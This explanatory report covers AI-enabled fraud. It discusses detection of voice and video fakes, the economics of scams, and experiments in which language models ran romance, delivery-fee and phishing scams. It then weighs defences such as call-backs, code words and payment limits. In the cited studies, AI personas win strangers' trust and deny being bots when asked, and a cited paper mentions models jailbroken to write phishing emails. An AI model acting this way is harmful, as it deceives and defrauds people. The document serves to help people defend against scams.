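| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 31% |

A listener can learn far more from the caller's request than from the voice. When a call sounds fake to the listener, the odds that it is fake about double. If an urgent request for money raises the chance of a fake from one in a thousand to one in ten, it multiplies the odds by 111.

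The last column matters most to someone who is about to pay. Suppose a caller asks for $5,000, one in ten such calls is fake, and this one sounds genuine. The chance that it is fake is still nearly 5 per cent, so someone who paid straight away would lose about $238 on average, far more than the ten minutes needed to call back are worth.

Detection software would do better than people but would have the same problem. The program Müller and Choong used for comparison was right 94.5 per cent of the time. (Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells speech technology.) If the program were equally accurate on fake and genuine calls, and one call in a thousand were fake, more than 98 per cent of its warnings would be false alarms. Its accuracy also fell to 83.7 per cent on speech generated by language models, and detection programs often do worse on speech from systems that were not in their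 training data.

### Video and images

People seem to find fake images and videos at least as hard to spot as fake voices. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined results from 56 papers, covering 86,155 participants. Average accuracy across voices, images, video and text was 55.5 per cent, which was not clearly better than guessing. People did best on voices, at 62 per cent, but that average came from only eight results and had a margin of error from 38 to 83 per cent, according to the preprint, *As good as chance*. Such a wide range mostly shows how much accuracy depends on the fakes and the test.

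Video results vary too. In *Is this real?* (2026), people told real videos from deepfakes rather well and did better than a detection program. For still images of faces, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent in experiments that tried to improve people's performance, but advised caution about how useful this would be in practice. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) found that skill with faces did not carry over to voices, so someone who does well on a quiz about fake photographs shouldn't expect to recognise a fake call.

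Even telling people the answers improves their accuracy only modestly. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos and told them after each judgement whether the video was real. The participants then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent on one set and from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent on the other. Participants caught more fakes without rejecting more genuine videos, so they had not just become more suspicious. But some may have remembered the answers, and the study didn't test them on new videos. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

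### Listening for odd pauses

Advice to listen for odd pauses, a flat tone or strange breathing is based on the faults of particular systems. It may still help against older systems, but criminals can avoid many of these faults by using a better service or changing the script. Bhatti and colleagues typed "uh" and "um" into the text that their artificial voices read. Listeners took these hesitations as signs of a human speaker, and one wrote that a clip was "too genuine" to be AI.

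People also disagree about what to listen for. Some of these listeners took a change of pace for human error, while others took it for a software glitch. When Barrington and colleagues asked people how they had decided, many mentioned background noise, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on accuracy. The least accurate listeners relied on breathing as often as on inflection, the rise and fall of the voice. The most accurate relied more on the speed of speech, which the researchers think may still be a useful cue. That comparison depends on people's own accounts, and newer systems may imitate speed better.

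Barrington and colleagues make a more promising suggestion: keep the caller talking by asking open-ended questions. In a follow-up test with 30 people, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips, 77 per cent for unscripted ones, and 83 per cent for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of a script or the extra length had helped. They also did not test live conversations. A question about something only the real person would know might expose the caller even if the voice was perfect, but a longer call also gives a scammer more time to persuade.

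An odd pause can still be a good reason to check who is calling, but not hearing one doesn't make it safe to skip the check, especially if the voice was cloned with a commercial service. If half of all urgent requests for money used such a service, and people recognised its voices as fake as often as the 2026 players did, about 38 per cent of the calls that sounded genuine would be fake.

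## Experiments in which AI ran the scam

A scam may start with a cloned voice, but someone still has to answer the victim's questions, calm their doubts and ask for the money. That took hours of human work until recently, but language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now do much of it. Experiments so far provide stronger evidence that AI makes scams cheaper than that it makes them more persuasive, but lower costs alone put more people at risk.

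### The cost of pursuing the wrong people

Sending a million emails costs a scammer almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes time, and most of them will back out before they pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, expressed the scammer's expected profit as:

N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

N is the number of people the scammer could pursue, and d is the share who would pay. The scammer pursues a share t of those future victims and a share f of everyone else. G is the net gain from each victim, and C is the cost of pursuing each person who never pays. Scammers want a high t and a low f, but they can only guess who will pay, so pursuing more future victims also means wasting time on more of the others.

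Suppose that 100 people in a group of 100,000 would each lose $2,000 to a scam, and that each of the others would waste $20 of the scammer's labour. The scammer would lose about $1.8 million by pursuing everyone, so would do better by being selective. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer comparing a future victim with someone who won't fall for the scam can pick out the victim 90 per cent of the time. The table shows that scammer's most profitable choice at two levels of C. The other numbers are invented.

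| | C = $20 | C = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Future victims pursued (t) | 36% | 99% |
| Other people pursued (f) | 1.5% | 64% |
| Total number of people pursued | about 1,500 | about 64,300 |
| People defrauded | 36 | 99 |
| Profit | $42,000 | $184,000 |

When C is $20, 64 of the 100 people who would have paid escape because they look like poor prospects. They have done nothing to protect themselves. When C falls to $0.20, 63 of those 64 lose their money, although the scam is no more convincing.

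People with little money also become worth pursuing. If someone has a one-in-100 chance of paying, a scammer needs to gain more than 99 times C to justify the attempt. That is $1,980 when C is $20, but only $19.80 when C is 20 cents. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) likewise predicts that more people will need precautions that once mattered mainly for officials, dissidents and the wealthy.

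Cheap labour also weakens the protection that careful people give everyone else. Suppose good advice made 90 of the 100 future victims safe. With C at $20, so few would remain that the scammer would pursue only about 5 per cent of them, but with C at 20 cents, the scammer would still pursue 82 per cent.

Herley used the model to explain why so many scam emails told absurd stories about Nigerian millions. These stories put off everyone except the people most likely to pay, which keeps f low. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money. But Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeeded. Many Nigerian ones may have come from beginners who copied an old format and made little from it.

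*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that scammers select their targets. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which scammers befriend or court people for weeks and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Workers asked early on about a target's job and investments, and dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. Someone who is slow to trust could therefore put a scammer off without ever recognising the scam, but a scammer who uses a program to hold the conversations has less reason to give up on such people.

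### What an AI conversation costs

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) measured the cost of automating a simple scam. Ten language models played a seller who offered free patio furniture but asked for a delivery fee in advance, either the full $70 or $35 with the rest on arrival. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each.

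The simulated buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61 per cent. This does not show how often real people would pay, because Squire instructed the simulated buyers to want the furniture and told them what would persuade them. The cost is more informative, because if each conversation costs 1.5 cents and each victim pays $35, a scammer can profit from talking to everyone as long as one person in about 2,300 pays. If a worker earning $2 an hour spent ten minutes on each conversation instead, about one person in 106 would have to pay.

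Those sums cover only the conversation. Scammers also need accounts that marketplaces won't close and a way to move the stolen money, and cheaper conversation does little to reduce those costs. The simulated buyers also usually paid by the third turn, and longer scams cost more to automate.

### A week of conversation with an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could handle the longer, trust-building part of a romance-baiting scam. They recruited participants, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. For seven days, participants texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a member of university staff with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was a program that used two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants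 believed that both partners were people.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 participants, ten (46 per cent) did so for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human.

A difference of six people is weak evidence that the AI was more persuasive. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from 27 to 65 per cent for the AI and from 7 to 39 per cent for the human. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the app for the human also installed one for the AI, two equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody installed both, the figure would be about 18 per cent.

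The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were poor substitutes for professional scammers, who have months of practice and, in many compounds, face violence if they miss their targets. People are also much more willing to install a free app for a new friend than to invest their savings.

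The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants rated the AI higher on a combined trust score, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). They also sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Several said it was a good listener, and one called it "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all changed their minds. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it blamed its memory and the conversation continued.

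The experiment therefore shows that an AI can win a stranger's trust over a week, but not whether it does so better than a practised criminal. It also provides little evidence about first contact, because the researchers told participants to keep chatting, whereas most people can ignore a text from a stranger. Newer models have since replaced the two the researchers used, so a repeat might favour the AI more.

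### Phishing emails written by AI

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on a link. They lost no money, and the researchers did not test whether they would have entered a password or made a payment. One of the 12, a retired doctor aged 85, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

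The volunteers received no human-written phishing emails for comparison, so the result cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective. It also cannot show whether older people are especially vulnerable, because no younger people took part. Volunteers clicked on about 4.5 per cent of the emails, a smaller share than the hospital staff in San Diego did, but the two groups received different emails and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

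*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a small experiment from 2024, with 101 participants, that compared AI with human experts. Personalised emails from AI and from human experts each drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, compared with 12 per cent in a control group.

A much larger test found that AI fell well short of a human expert. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. For the personalised emails, a program searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the results and wrote a message based on them. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people.

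| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% |

Generic emails written with AI had no clear advantage over those written by hand. Personalising emails with AI probably came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it. The personalised emails got almost three times as many clicks per recipient as the generic ones, but they went to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. In smaller groups of people who did have public information, 3.3 to 7.6 per cent clicked on generic emails, or about 6 per cent on average.

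The researcher was more persuasive, although the small group makes the 24.2 per cent click rate uncertain by about eight points either way. But the researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or 29 minutes for each click. The program's emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents for each click. In Herley's terms, a scammer can accept a much lower success rate if each failure costs so little. Czybik and colleagues also used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware, so a scammer with a better model could probably get closer to the researcher's click rate.

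### When personal details give the scam away

About 6 per cent of the staff with the most public information online clicked on the AI's personalised emails, compared with more than 12 per cent of those with less, even though the extra information should have made them easier to deceive. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased more and used fewer specific details, which may have made its emails less convincing. Staff with the largest public profiles may also be more wary of email from strangers.

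Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of detail directly. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had an AI write eight phishing emails for each person. Participants rated how convincing each email was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

| What the AI knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
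|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detail helped the scam on average, but adding job responsibilities made no difference to the share of participants who would open the link. When participants explained their ratings, about a third of their comments on personal relevance gave reasons for suspicion. One email told someone to fetch their lesson plans, though they did not write any, and another mentioned an events team that did not exist. Each extra detail gives a scammer another chance to be wrong, at least when the recipient knows the facts better.

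Participants knew that all the emails were fake, so the percentages do not predict how many people would click at work. Francia and colleagues included no genuine emails, so they could not measure how well people told genuine emails from fake ones. Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, while more people would simply delete it. If employees did the same, colleagues who received a similar email would be less likely to get a warning.

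### How much AI scammers use

These experiments show what AI can do when researchers set it up to deceive people. Evidence from scam operations suggests that they used AI in a more limited way, at least until 2025. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies based on a victim's earlier texts. Operations also routinely used AI to swap faces in short video calls meant to prove the scammer's identity.

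A person usually still controlled the conversation. Some operations had begun using AI to vary their opening messages or help one worker chat with several victims at once. But none of the insiders described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Senior staff also kept control of the final stage, when scammers persuade the victim to invest.

The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to using AI, because the forced labour of trafficked people was still cheaper. That may soon change. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. The operations also have plenty of work to automate. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, mostly by text and from scripts.

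The interviews are the most direct evidence available on scammers' use of AI, but the people interviewed are not a representative sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, and concentrated on compounds in Southeast Asia. Small groups that run other kinds of scam may use AI more or less than these compounds do.

Records of real scams provide less evidence about AI's role. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed scam texts that people had posted on Reddit and found that scams asking for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became widely available in the same period, but so did ready-made phishing kits, and a text message rarely shows who or what wrote it. The FBI's count of AI-related losses is also limited by the difficulty of telling whether a scammer used AI.

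### Advice about the wording and advice about the request

Advice to look for bad spelling no longer helps much, because language models generally do not make spelling mistakes (Hazell, 2023, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*). Advice to look for a generic greeting is also out of date, because a program can now look up someone's name and job for about 3 cents.

Some checks that seem stronger also fail. A brief video call proves little if scammers routinely swap faces. Asking an online friend whether they are a bot may not help either. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of that question to three commercial models playing their scam persona, and every response was a denial. People also cannot rely on email filters to catch what they miss. In the test by Czybik and colleagues, the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

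Asking a seller for a name and phone number may increase a buyer's risk. Squire's most guarded simulated buyer refused to pay a stranger in advance without evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person. One model gave this buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

Advice about what the scammer asks for works better. The guarded buyer paid nothing in advance in 186 of the 236 conversations in which the AI tried to sell to it. In 112 of them, the seller agreed to accept payment on delivery, and in the other 74 the buyer walked away. A more easily reassured buyer often accepted an offer to pay half now and half later, which still gave the scammer $35. The buyers were simulated, but Squire's conclusion also applies to people, who should not pay in advance for something they have not seen in person.

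What an email asked for also made human participants suspicious. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, about three quarters of the comments on the request were reasons to distrust the email. Of the 62 comments on the choice of channel, 58 were also reasons for distrust, often because a real colleague would have called or used the office chat program.

A scam earns nothing unless the victim eventually hands over money, a passcode or access to an account, so rules about requests for these remain useful however well AI writes. They also cause few false alarms, because a genuine bank does not ask customers to read out a passcode, and most honest sellers can wait for payment until a buyer has seen the goods. Rules against clicking on links are much less practical, since genuine emails routinely contain them.

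A rule can fail if it depends on how the victim sees the other person. "Never send money to strangers" no longer seems to apply once the scammer has become a friend. A rule against investing through any website or app that an online acquaintance recommends would still apply, and it is easier to adopt before the friendship begins.

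## Call-backs and code words against impersonation

A rule against sending money to online friends does not cover a request that seems to come from a boss or a daughter. People sometimes need to pay when someone they know asks, so a more practical rule is to confirm who is asking first. They can call the person back on a number they already had, or ask for a code word the two of them agreed on earlier. If people use them, both checks can work even against a perfect imitation.

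### Arup's fake video meeting

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the CFO and other staff. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that everyone else on the call was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), according to SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

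The police believed that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using video and audio of the officer from the internet. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, adds that the fraudsters ended the meeting under a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, they had asked the employee only to introduce himself briefly.

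The employee could have called head office as soon as the first message made him suspicious. Instead, he let a meeting arranged by the senders of that message settle his doubts. He could also have called before each transfer, which averaged $1.7 million. The fraud came to light when he contacted head office, about a week after the first message according to Fortune (2024), or a week after the transfers according to The Standard.

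Asking a nearby colleague might not have helped, because the fraudsters had also contacted and deceived other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video. Hearing the same story through several channels does not confirm it if the fraudsters chose every channel.

Scammers still use this method. In May 2026, Singapore police warned of fake video meetings with political leaders, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). One businessman, who was invited by WhatsApp and email, lost more than S$4.9 million. He may not have had any official's personal number, but he could have called the Prime Minister's office on its published number.

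### Ferrari's question about a book

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. He then received a call from a voice that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a currency transaction and said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

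This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the incident, and Ferrari declined to comment. If it is accurate, the executive made the check before any money moved, and it took a few seconds. But he already had reasons for doubt, because the number and profile picture were unfamiliar and the voice sounded slightly mechanical. A better voice clone calling from Vigna's usual number might not have prompted the question, though the question would have exposed it just as well.

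### A false kidnapping in California

On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro answered a call from an unknown number and heard a crying voice that she was certain was her daughter's. A man then said that a drug cartel had taken her daughter, and he demanded $20,000. *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), her testimony to the US Senate, describes the next five and a half hours. The man ordered her to keep her phone charged and stay on the line, and said that she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch. He listened while she went from shop to shop sending money to Mexico.

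Her husband had the first good chance to check. As she left the house, she mouthed to him that their daughter had been kidnapped, but he did not understand. A written note asking him to call their daughter might have ended the scam before she paid anything. Later she locked her keys in the car and called him to pick her up, and he began sending money too. Together they paid $5,400. They called their daughter only when the man said he had released her, and she answered from work.

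Arshad (2026) attributes the voice to AI in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, but Del Mastro's account doesn't establish how the caller produced it. A call to the daughter would have exposed the lie either way. The BBC (2026) describes a similar case in which a caller spent 20 minutes threatening to kill a woman's son unless she brought $7,500 to a car park. Her other son got hold of his brother, who was at a football game, just in time.

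### Calling back

To call back, a person ends the conversation, calls a number they had before the request arrived, and asks whether the request is real. The number can come from an address book, earlier paperwork or the back of a bank card, but it should not come from the message. Waiting for the other person to ring again does not confirm who they are, because scammers can fake the number that appears on the screen.

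Security specialists call this "out-of-band" verification. Xavier (2025) argues in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that it works because an attacker would have to compromise two independent channels at once. This claim is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but a voice clone alone clearly doesn't give a scammer access to the impersonated person's phone.

A call-back can work even when the voice is real. The Standard reports a Hong Kong case in which a scammer hijacked a parent's WhatsApp account, copied old voice messages from the daughter and deleted the chat with her. The scammer then created a new contact with her nickname and picture, and used the messages to support a request for HK$200,000. A bank employee suggested calling the daughter, and the parent kept the money. Even perfect detection software would not have flagged the recordings, because they were genuine.

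A call-back could have failed in the same case, because pressing the call button beside the daughter's name in WhatsApp could have connected the parent to the scammer. Another Hong Kong man lost more than HK$10 million after scammers took over his father's account and sent voice messages that closely resembled his father's speech, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1648*. Replying in the same chat would have been useless, but an ordinary phone call to his father would probably have worked, unless the scammers also controlled the father's phone number.

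Hijacked accounts are common enough for this to matter. Hong Kong police handled 1,993 WhatsApp hijackings from January to July 2026, up 170 per cent on a year earlier, with losses of HK$146.3 million, according to the city's public broadcaster (RTHK, 2026). The hijackers mostly relied on ordinary phishing texts. Once inside an account, they study old chats to copy how its owner writes, The Standard reports. They could also find the answer to a question like the Ferrari executive's if the book had come up in those chats.

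A relative may also fail to answer because they are asleep, on a plane or at work. A frightened parent may wrongly take the silence as confirmation of the emergency. Families can reduce this problem by keeping a second number for each person, such as a workplace's or a flatmate's. For a bank or government office, the difficulty is finding the right number. Scammers can push fake websites to the top of search results, so a number from a card or an old statement is safer than one from a search.

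### Code words and other shared secrets

A code word lets someone check a caller without hanging up. Family members choose a word or phrase that outsiders could not guess or find online, and anyone who receives an urgent request asks for it. The FBI and Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau both recommend this, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026). A correct answer proves that the caller knows the word, but not that the story is true or that the word is still secret.

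The same article describes a blogger's proposal for a code that changes every 30 seconds. Everyone in the family scans one QR code into an authenticator app, the kind that generates codes for signing in to websites. The QR code contains a secret key, which each phone combines with the current time to calculate the same six digits. During a call, one person reads out half of the digits and the other reads out the rest. Someone guessing three digits has a one-in-1,000 chance of being right, and an overheard code soon expires.

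| Secret | A scammer can pass if they | The real person can fail if they |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code word | overheard it or tricked a relative into revealing it | have forgotten it |
| Personal question | found the answer online or in stolen messages | don't remember the event |
| Rotating code | have a family member's unlocked phone, or are on another call with a relative who reads out the digits | have lost their phone |

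A caller who has lost their phone can't give the rotating code. This is a serious weakness, because "I've lost my phone" is common in both real emergencies and fake ones. A fixed word works from any phone, so it is more practical for most families, even though it is easier to steal.

A right answer tells the listener much more than a wrong one. Suppose one urgent request in ten is fake, 1 per cent of scammers know the word, and 30 per cent of genuine relatives forget it under stress. These figures are invented. After a correct answer, the chance that the call is fake is:

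(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.16 per cent

After a wrong answer, the chance that the caller is an impostor is about 27 per cent, so most callers who failed would still be genuine. Hanging up without calling back could leave a relative without help. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, sensibly advises people to end the call and ring the relative's saved number if the caller forgets the code word.

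Code words are weakest in a kidnapping scam. Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice only briefly before a man took over, so she had little chance to ask for a code word. A real captive also might not be free to give one. Calling the daughter from another phone would be a better test.

### Whether people would use them in a crisis

A call-back or code word can help only if people think to use it. Scammers told Jennifer DeStefano that they had kidnapped her daughter, and she testified that people almost never stop a relative in despair to confirm who they are. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her testimony while recommending code words as a simple defence.

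There seems to be no trial of whether code words reduce losses, and no good measure of how many households have one, remember it months later and ask for it under pressure. Success stories are weak evidence. The Ferrari attempt became news because a personal question worked, and nobody knows how often people forget to ask one. The closest trial evidence comes from Uganda, where people who had practised "stop, check, act" reported fewer losses. That trial did not test code words, and checking with a trusted source was only one part of the lesson.

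A trial to test whether code words reduce losses would have to be very large. If one household in 1,000 lost money each year to someone impersonating a relative, and code words halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 households in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could more easily ask families to choose a code word, call them months later, with their consent, in a relative's cloned voice, and count how many people asked for the word. However, people who had agreed to take part might be more alert than usual.

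Code words may pass Herley's test, but not by much. If four adults spend five minutes each agreeing on a word, their time is worth $12.67 at average US earnings. Reported losses to imposter scams of all kinds are about $13 per adult a year, or $260 for the four of them over five years. To justify the time, the word would have to prevent about 5 per cent of those losses. It might not, because people posing as relatives account for only part of imposter fraud, although unreported losses would strengthen the case. A call-back needs no preparation and also works against people posing as employers, lawyers or banks.

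A family might agree to confirm every unexpected request for money above $200, however genuine it sounds. A demand for secrecy is another useful reason to check, because it discourages the victim from calling the person who could expose the scam. The Arup message concerned a secret transaction, the fake Vigna asked for "utmost discretion", and the Singapore scammers wanted a confidentiality agreement.

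### How much fraud these checks could reach

The FBI's figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how much fraud depends on impersonating someone the victim could contact independently. The table shows losses from IC3 and their shares of the $20.877 billion total. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a colleague or business partner, or hijack that person's email, to obtain a payment.

| Type of fraud | Reported loss | Share of total | Whom the victim could call |
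|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | 14% | The colleague, supplier or lawyer |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | 10% | The real company or bank |
| Government impersonation | $0.8 billion | 4% | The real agency |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | 41% | Usually nobody the victim already knows |
| Confidence and romance | $0.9 billion | 4% | Usually nobody the victim already knows |

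The first three types add up to about 28 per cent of reported losses. This is a rough ceiling on what checking could prevent, because it assumes every victim checks and every check works. If half of the victims checked and nine in ten of those checks succeeded, checking would prevent about 13 per cent of all losses, or $2.7 billion. Technical support victims may be especially hard to reach, because a fake alert often includes a phone number, and someone who calls it may believe they are already checking.

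The 28 per cent ceiling is too high for households, because business email compromise mainly affects organisations. The other two types make up 14 per cent of the total. But the sum also leaves out some fraud that a call could stop, such as false family emergencies, which are not among the ten largest types, and fake job offers, which an applicant could check by calling the employer. Adding all $363 million of employment fraud would raise the ceiling to 30 per cent.

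Unreported fraud could change these shares in either direction. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported amount, and nobody knows whether victims of different scams are equally likely to report them.

The ceiling is about the same for fraud that victims connected with AI. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted, which leaves at most 29 per cent for all other types. Most of the money went to schemes in which the victim had no familiar person to call, although scams that imitate relatives get much of the public attention. Fake celebrity advertisements impersonate real people, but viewers can rarely contact the celebrity.

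### Payment limits and delays

Limits and delays can help with both impersonation and investment fraud. A limit of m dollars a day caps the loss at m × T, where T is the number of days before the victim discovers the fraud. The limit therefore works best when the victim finds out quickly.

Scammers who had hijacked his father's account first asked the Hong Kong man for HK$1 million, according to TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million*. He then made repeated transfers until his savings were gone. With a transfer limit of HK$100,000 a day, the scammers would have had to keep up the pretence for 100 days to take HK$10 million, and he would probably have spoken to his father in that time. But in an investment scam that lasts 90 days, a limit of $1,000 a day would still allow a loss of $90,000, and a victim who trusts the scheme may raise the limit.

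Delays have to cover the payment method the scammer chooses. Del Mastro and her husband sent cash through money-transfer counters, some of it available to the recipient within ten minutes. A hold on transfers from their bank account would not have stopped those payments. If the counters had held the money for six hours, the couple would have found out their daughter was safe before anyone could collect it. Such a hold would also delay money sent for real emergencies, so it makes more sense for a first payment to a stranger abroad than for regular payments to family.

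### A second person

Someone outside the conversation can help when the victim has no doubts. The bank employee in Hong Kong only had to notice an unusual payment and suggest a call, without knowing whether the voice messages were fake. A friend could also question an investment that the victim fully believed in, which a call-back cannot do.

A second person is much less useful if they hear only the scammer's version. Del Mastro's husband became another source of money once he had joined the call, and the Arup employee's colleagues had heard from the same false executive. If two people would each miss a scam half the time and they judged it separately, both would miss it only a quarter of the time. If the second person simply accepted what the first believed, the scam would still succeed half the time.

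Companies that require two people to approve a payment should have the second person personally contact the supposed sender. In families, whoever is not on the phone can make this check. People who live alone are at a disadvantage, and scammers often tell victims to keep quiet because a friend might recognize the scam.

### Keeping recordings off the internet

Kowatek's *Your AI clone could target your family, but there’s a simple defense* reports that the FBI also recommends limiting public access to recordings of one's voice. This could make it harder to clone the voice of someone who has very few recordings online, but a short recording is enough to defeat the precaution. *Week 31* (2026), from the Swiss government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC), says a convincing clone needs around ten seconds of audio. Arshad cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds produced an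 85 per cent match.

Most people cannot keep ten seconds of speech private. Voicemail greetings, relatives' videos and answered calls can all provide that much, and a hijacked messaging account may contain years of voice messages. Executives have to speak in public for their jobs. Making old videos private may still be worth a few minutes, but deleting a whole online presence would take much more effort and would not help the family identify a caller.

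Companies that sell cloning software are in a better position to prevent misuse. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six products in 2025. According to Arshad, four of them let researchers clone a voice from public audio after just ticking a box saying they had the right to. The other two made this harder.

### Asking an AI assistant

A chatbot can offer a second opinion at any hour and may be less embarrassing to consult than a relative. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested such advice by giving five language models 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of which involved scammers. The models read each conversation in stages and chose each time whether the renter should continue, verify something, heed a warning or stop. The researchers counted any choice other than "continue" as an intervention.

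| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in genuine conversations | Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | Cannot be calculated |

The best model was far more accurate than people are in listening tests, though the tasks differ and the 1.7 per cent figure represents only one genuine conversation out of 60. Llama intervened more often in genuine conversations than in scams. It also intervened almost twice as often when a scam used openly suspicious wording as when the wording was neutral. People who look for bad spelling have the same weakness. Someone who asks an AI for help could therefore get excellent advice or advice that is worse than none, depending on the model. Companies have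 since released stronger models, but people may still be using older or smaller ones.

An assistant can also warn about a real scam for the wrong reason. In 60 of the scams, the contact used real details of a home that they had no right to rent out. Claude intervened in 51 of these but correctly identified the problem at its first intervention in only 16. A renter who is warned only about the contact's identity might confirm that the person is real and then pay them, even though they have no connection with the property.

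Xu and colleagues did not test whether people would follow the advice, and their scammers did not adapt to it. An assistant that sees only a chat cannot know whether a daughter is really in trouble, so its most useful advice would often be to call her. Someone like Del Mastro, with a caller listening to every sound, might never be able to ask the assistant for help.

### Automatic warnings on phones

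Some phones can analyse a call as it happens and warn the user if it resembles a scam. This can help people who aren't yet suspicious enough to ask a chatbot. Software that checks what the caller asks for can also work against a perfect voice clone or a criminal using their own voice.

But if the software checked every call, most of its warnings would be false alarms, as with software that tries to detect cloned voices, and users might learn to ignore them. Many more of its warnings would be correct if it gave them only when a caller urgently asked for money. If one in ten of those calls was a scam, and the software matched the best model's results on the rental conversations, about 86 per cent of its warnings would be correct. The warning should tell the user to hang up and call a known number, because a caller who has prepared the victim for "security messages" can persuade them to ignore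 a general alert.

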